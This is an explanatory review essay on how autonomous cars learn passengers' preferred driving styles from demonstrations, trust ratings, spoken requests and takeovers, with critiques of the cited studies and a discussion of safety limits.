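The three weights add up to 1, and the car plans the ride with the lowest cost. A passenger who is always late has a large w1, and one who gets carsick has a large w3. The car has to learn its passenger's weights, and the obvious source is the passenger's own driving.

### Why people's own driving misleads the car

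*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people want a car to copy their driving. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. At a later session they rode as passengers while the car performed some of the same manoeuvres in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell the students that their own driving was among the four, and changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that they wouldn't recognise it.

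People preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style in at least one of the four test tasks. Yet in each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own. Between 46% and 67% misidentified their own style, however, compared with the 75% expected from guessing among four styles.

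The preference for defensive driving was significant in only two tasks, a lane change with another car approaching fast from behind and a left turn after a stop light. In another task, the average choice was slightly more aggressive than people's own driving. The simulator didn't move, so passengers couldn't feel the braking. The main test seems to treat about 60 choices from 15 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

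If the finding holds, it undermines a basic assumption of learning from demonstration, that the way people drive shows how they want to be driven. Suppose a woman stays 1.2 seconds behind the car ahead when she drives, because she knows when she is about to brake, but wants a gap of 2 seconds when a computer is driving. Her driving is good evidence of what she wants as a driver, but a car that uses it to infer what she wants as a passenger will settle on 1.2 seconds, and another hundred hours of her driving will only increase its confidence in that figure.

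If the car asked the passenger whether it should drive as she does, she would probably say yes and then dislike the result. Basu and colleagues conclude that the car needs other kinds of input. The simplest option would be to let her try several driving styles and choose one.

Later studies mostly support caution as the safer default. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic, and only some preferred a style like their own. *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust* measured trust directly and found that both careful and aggressive drivers trusted careful cars more than aggressive ones.

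Some passengers are exceptions. A survey described in Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* found that people who already trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car that drove about as aggressively as they did.

### Starting from the driver's style and adjusting it

Even if people's own driving is a biased guide to how they want to be driven, a car could start from it and correct the bias. Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) built a system for this in *MAVERIC*. A neural network uses data from someone's driving to summarise their style in three numbers, then uses those numbers to predict the speed and following distance they would choose and when they would change lanes. The researchers also trained the network to predict each driver's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. This gave them a direction in which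 to shift the three numbers to make the car more or less aggressive while leaving some other habits, such as time spent in the left lane, roughly unchanged.

They trained the network on 30 people and tested it on another 24. Each of the 24 drove for about ten minutes and then rode in four versions of the car. One copied their driving, one was more aggressive, one was more cautious, and one differed in other ways. The copy matched people's speed with 94% accuracy and their time gap to the car ahead with 80%. More than a fifth of participants preferred the more aggressive version to the copy, and more than a quarter preferred the cautious one.

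Schrum and colleagues measured trust after each ride and looked for traits that predict which version a person trusts. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to trust the aggressive version more than the copy, the opposite of what the work of Basu and colleagues suggests. Conscientious people tended to trust the cautious version more than the copy, and the researchers infer that such people want a more cautious car. But the printed correlations have the same sign for the aggressive version, so conscientious people also rated that version higher relative to the copy, and they may simply have disliked the copy.

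The evidence that perceived similarity raises trust is also unreliable. The paper reports a correlation of 0.16 across 96 ratings with p = 0.001, but that correlation and sample size would give a p-value of about 0.12. Either the reported correlation or the reported p-value must be wrong.

### Preferences that move with trust

A car that learns a driving style only once will be out of date if the passenger's preferences change. In *Toward Adaptive Driving Styles for Automated Driving with Users' Trust and Preferences*, Natarajan, Akash and Misu (2022) studied a car that keeps adapting. According to Bhat and colleagues, people trusted this kind of car more.

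*Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?* (Lee, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment that Akash and Misu also worked on. Thirty-six people used simulated partial automation whose driving style was fixed, adapted to their stated preferences, or adapted to how much they trusted the car after each event on the road. They liked the trust-based version best and took over from it least. Asking people how much they trust the car may therefore be a better guide to style than asking what style they want, although one experiment is weak evidence for this.

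Participants with more trust also favoured more aggressive driving and took over less. In *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues likewise found that trust helps predict the style people prefer and when they take over.

This creates two problems. First, weights that a car learns in the first week, when the driver is nervous, may be too cautious by the second month. Second, a car that drives more aggressively as trust grows leaves less room for error when its driver is watching the road least. With partial automation, the driver is supposed to step in when the car makes a mistake, so a rise in trust is a poor reason to shorten the following distance unless the car has also become better at braking.

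### Comparisons and spoken requests

Mo and colleagues infer a passenger's weights by comparing whole rides. They assume that the passenger preferred whichever of two rides produced the higher average emotion score, and update the weights by Bayesian inference. In simulation, the learned weights improved the average emotion score in seven of nine scenarios.

The passengers were simulated with three formulas, though, and the learning system received their emotions without error. A real car would have to infer emotions from something like a camera, and van Elburg and colleagues found that most of the faces their software could analyse stayed neutral throughout an uncomfortable drive.

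Comparisons take time to collect, so a car can start with data from other drivers. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) built a prior from four of five driving styles recorded on a test track and used the fifth to simulate a new user. This resembles the informed prior that worked well in the search task, but again no person judged the result.

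Passengers can also say what they want. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (2026) uses a language model to turn a request, including an indirect one, into aggressive, normal or conservative settings for an existing driving system.

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built the driving system itself on a small language model. The model takes in camera images, a description of the driver and remarks such as "I'm late for work". They collected data from 30 people who each drove 20 scenarios in a simulator. The system learned lasting habits from these drives and treated a spoken request as a temporary adjustment.

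Ten evaluators then compared the system's driving with recordings of four of the drivers and rated the similarity at 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10, even though two of the four were new to the system. An older method scored 3.5 to 6.2. But Basu and colleagues questioned the goal of matching a person's own driving, and nobody asked the drivers whether they would want to be passengers in a car that drove this way. Wang, Jiang and colleagues also describe Talk2Drive, an earlier system in which GPT-4 interpreted passengers' commands. It reduced takeovers in simple junction and parking scenarios, but takeovers measure reliance rather than trust.

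### Learning from takeovers

One advantage of takeovers over demonstrations as evidence of driving style is that people make them in response to the car's driving. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) tested a car that learns from takeovers. The car controls only its speed and remembers where on a route the driver pressed a pedal.

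After each trip, the program moves the start of the driver's input up to three seconds earlier, since people react late. It then averages the driver's speed with its own, since people also overreact, and smooths the result. If the car does 80 km/h on a stretch and the driver always speeds it up to 90, it will do 85 there on the next trip and 87.5 on the one after.

Forty-three regular users of driver assistance tried the ordinary system and then the learning one on a simulated country road. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and satisfaction with the car's speed rose from 3.06 to 4.14. Drivers spent 23% of the time intervening with the learning system, down from 55% with the ordinary one.

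Part of that fall occurred only because the learning system saved the driver's chosen speed between trips and counted only new changes, whereas the ordinary system didn't save it. Pedal use fell from 22% of the time to 12%, which is better evidence of learning. Everyone drove with the ordinary system first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The drivers' comments are relevant to trust, although the researchers did not measure it. Drivers most often complained that they were given no explanation for the car's behavior. It could show a set speed of 70 km/h but drive at a different speed because of something the driver had done on an earlier trip. For this reason, several people who preferred the learning system's speeds still rated the ordinary system higher overall.

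### What a takeover means

The car was designed to handle everything on the simulated road, so the program could treat every takeover as a preference. Real roads also contain situations that a car was not designed to handle. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), 17 people commuted for a week in cars with a similar system and recorded a spoken reason each time they intervened. They intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes.

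| Reason for intervening | Share, averaged over drivers |
|---|---|
| The driver preferred a different speed, timing or acceleration | 53.7% |
| Traffic that the system was not designed to handle | 27.7% |
| Wrong information from the sensors or map | 12.3% |
| Accident, unknown or other | 6.0% |

Almost half of the interventions therefore had no clear connection to driving style. People usually sped the car up out of preference, but they slowed it down for red lights and give-way junctions roughly twice as often as they did because they wanted a lower speed.

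The same press of the brake can mean that the car is following too closely for the driver's taste, that the driver fears the car has not seen a cyclist, or that the car really has not seen one. A press of the accelerator may reflect a lasting preference for speed or brief impatience because the driver is late.

A made-up example with two kinds of driver shows what happens when a car ignores this. A brisk driver puts a weight of 0.8 on saving time and 0.2 on comfort, while a gentle driver puts 0.4 on time and 0.6 on comfort. The car approaches junctions briskly, which would make a gentle driver brake at 30% of them and a brisk driver at 2%. Either driver must also brake at 20% of junctions because of traffic that the car can't handle.

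Suppose the driver is brisk and brakes at two junctions out of ten, about as many as one would expect. The car began with even odds, so its initial estimate of the weight on time was 0.6.

| | Each braking favours "gentle" by | Probability of "gentle" after ten junctions | Estimated weight on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that reads every takeover as style | 15 to 1 | 94% | 0.42 |
| Car that allows for traffic | 2 to 1 | 22% | 0.71 |

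Although its driver braked only when necessary, the first car has learned nearly the opposite of what the driver wants. It will now approach junctions very slowly. The driver will still have to brake at a fifth of them, and the car will treat this braking as further evidence that it is going too fast.

Fear affects this calculation in the same way as traffic. When a new driver brakes because they doubt the car will stop, the car learns to drive gently, and it may keep doing so after the driver's doubt has gone. A driver who trusts the car too much to brake causes the opposite error, and the car learns to drive less gently than they want.

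To reduce the ambiguity, the car can ask for a reason, as Schwager and colleagues did, though asking every 1.7 minutes would be too often. It can also wait until a driver has intervened at the same place on several trips, which makes it less likely that the cause was a passing mood or an accidental touch of the pedal. This precaution matters because some of the 43 drivers had trouble undoing what the system had learned from accidental presses.

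The car can also test small changes to its driving style, which should make complaints about style rarer without reducing how often braking for red lights occurs.

The movement of the controls is less useful for working out why a driver took over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) found that braking rises and falls sharply around a takeover, while steering stays elevated for several seconds. These patterns show how the driver intervened, but a frightened driver and an irritated one may brake similarly.

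### Who else is on the road

A passenger's choice of driving style also affects people outside the car. A passenger who likes short gaps between cars arrives earlier, but the driver in front shares the risk of a collision. The passenger's trust is not evidence that the car is safe for others, because someone can trust a car completely while it passes a cyclist too closely.

The risk is practical, because drivers often teach cars to exceed the speed limit. In the commuting study, about 85% of the preference-based speed changes on straight roads took the car above the limit. In MAVERIC, average speeds ranged from 54.5 mph for the least aggressive styles to 78.6 mph for the most aggressive, on a road with a limit of 55 mph. The system's controllers kept a safe distance from the car ahead but didn't stop the system from copying these speeds.

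*Drive My Way* shows how adapting a car's driving to a spoken request can reduce safety. An aggressive request raises the weight on efficiency and lets the car come closer in time to a collision before training penalises it. In tests that ended at the first crash, the system succeeded on 67.4% of routes after aggressive requests and 71.6% after conservative ones. A version with fixed weights succeeded on about 71% whatever the request, but its driving style hardly changed.

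Mo and colleagues offer a better way to divide the decision. Collision risk makes up half of their car's objective, and the passenger's three weights divide only the other half among speed, comfort and motion sickness. A separate program checks each plan for collisions over the next second and a half and overrides it if necessary. The program overrode plans in 1.6% of frames while the car was learning, and there were no collisions.

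That program can't guarantee safety because it relies on predicting what other vehicles will do. It was also tested only on a simulated motorway without pedestrians or cyclists. The principle still applies on busier roads. A passenger who says "I'm late for work" may get quicker acceleration on an empty road, but the car should still obey the speed limit and keep the same safety margins.
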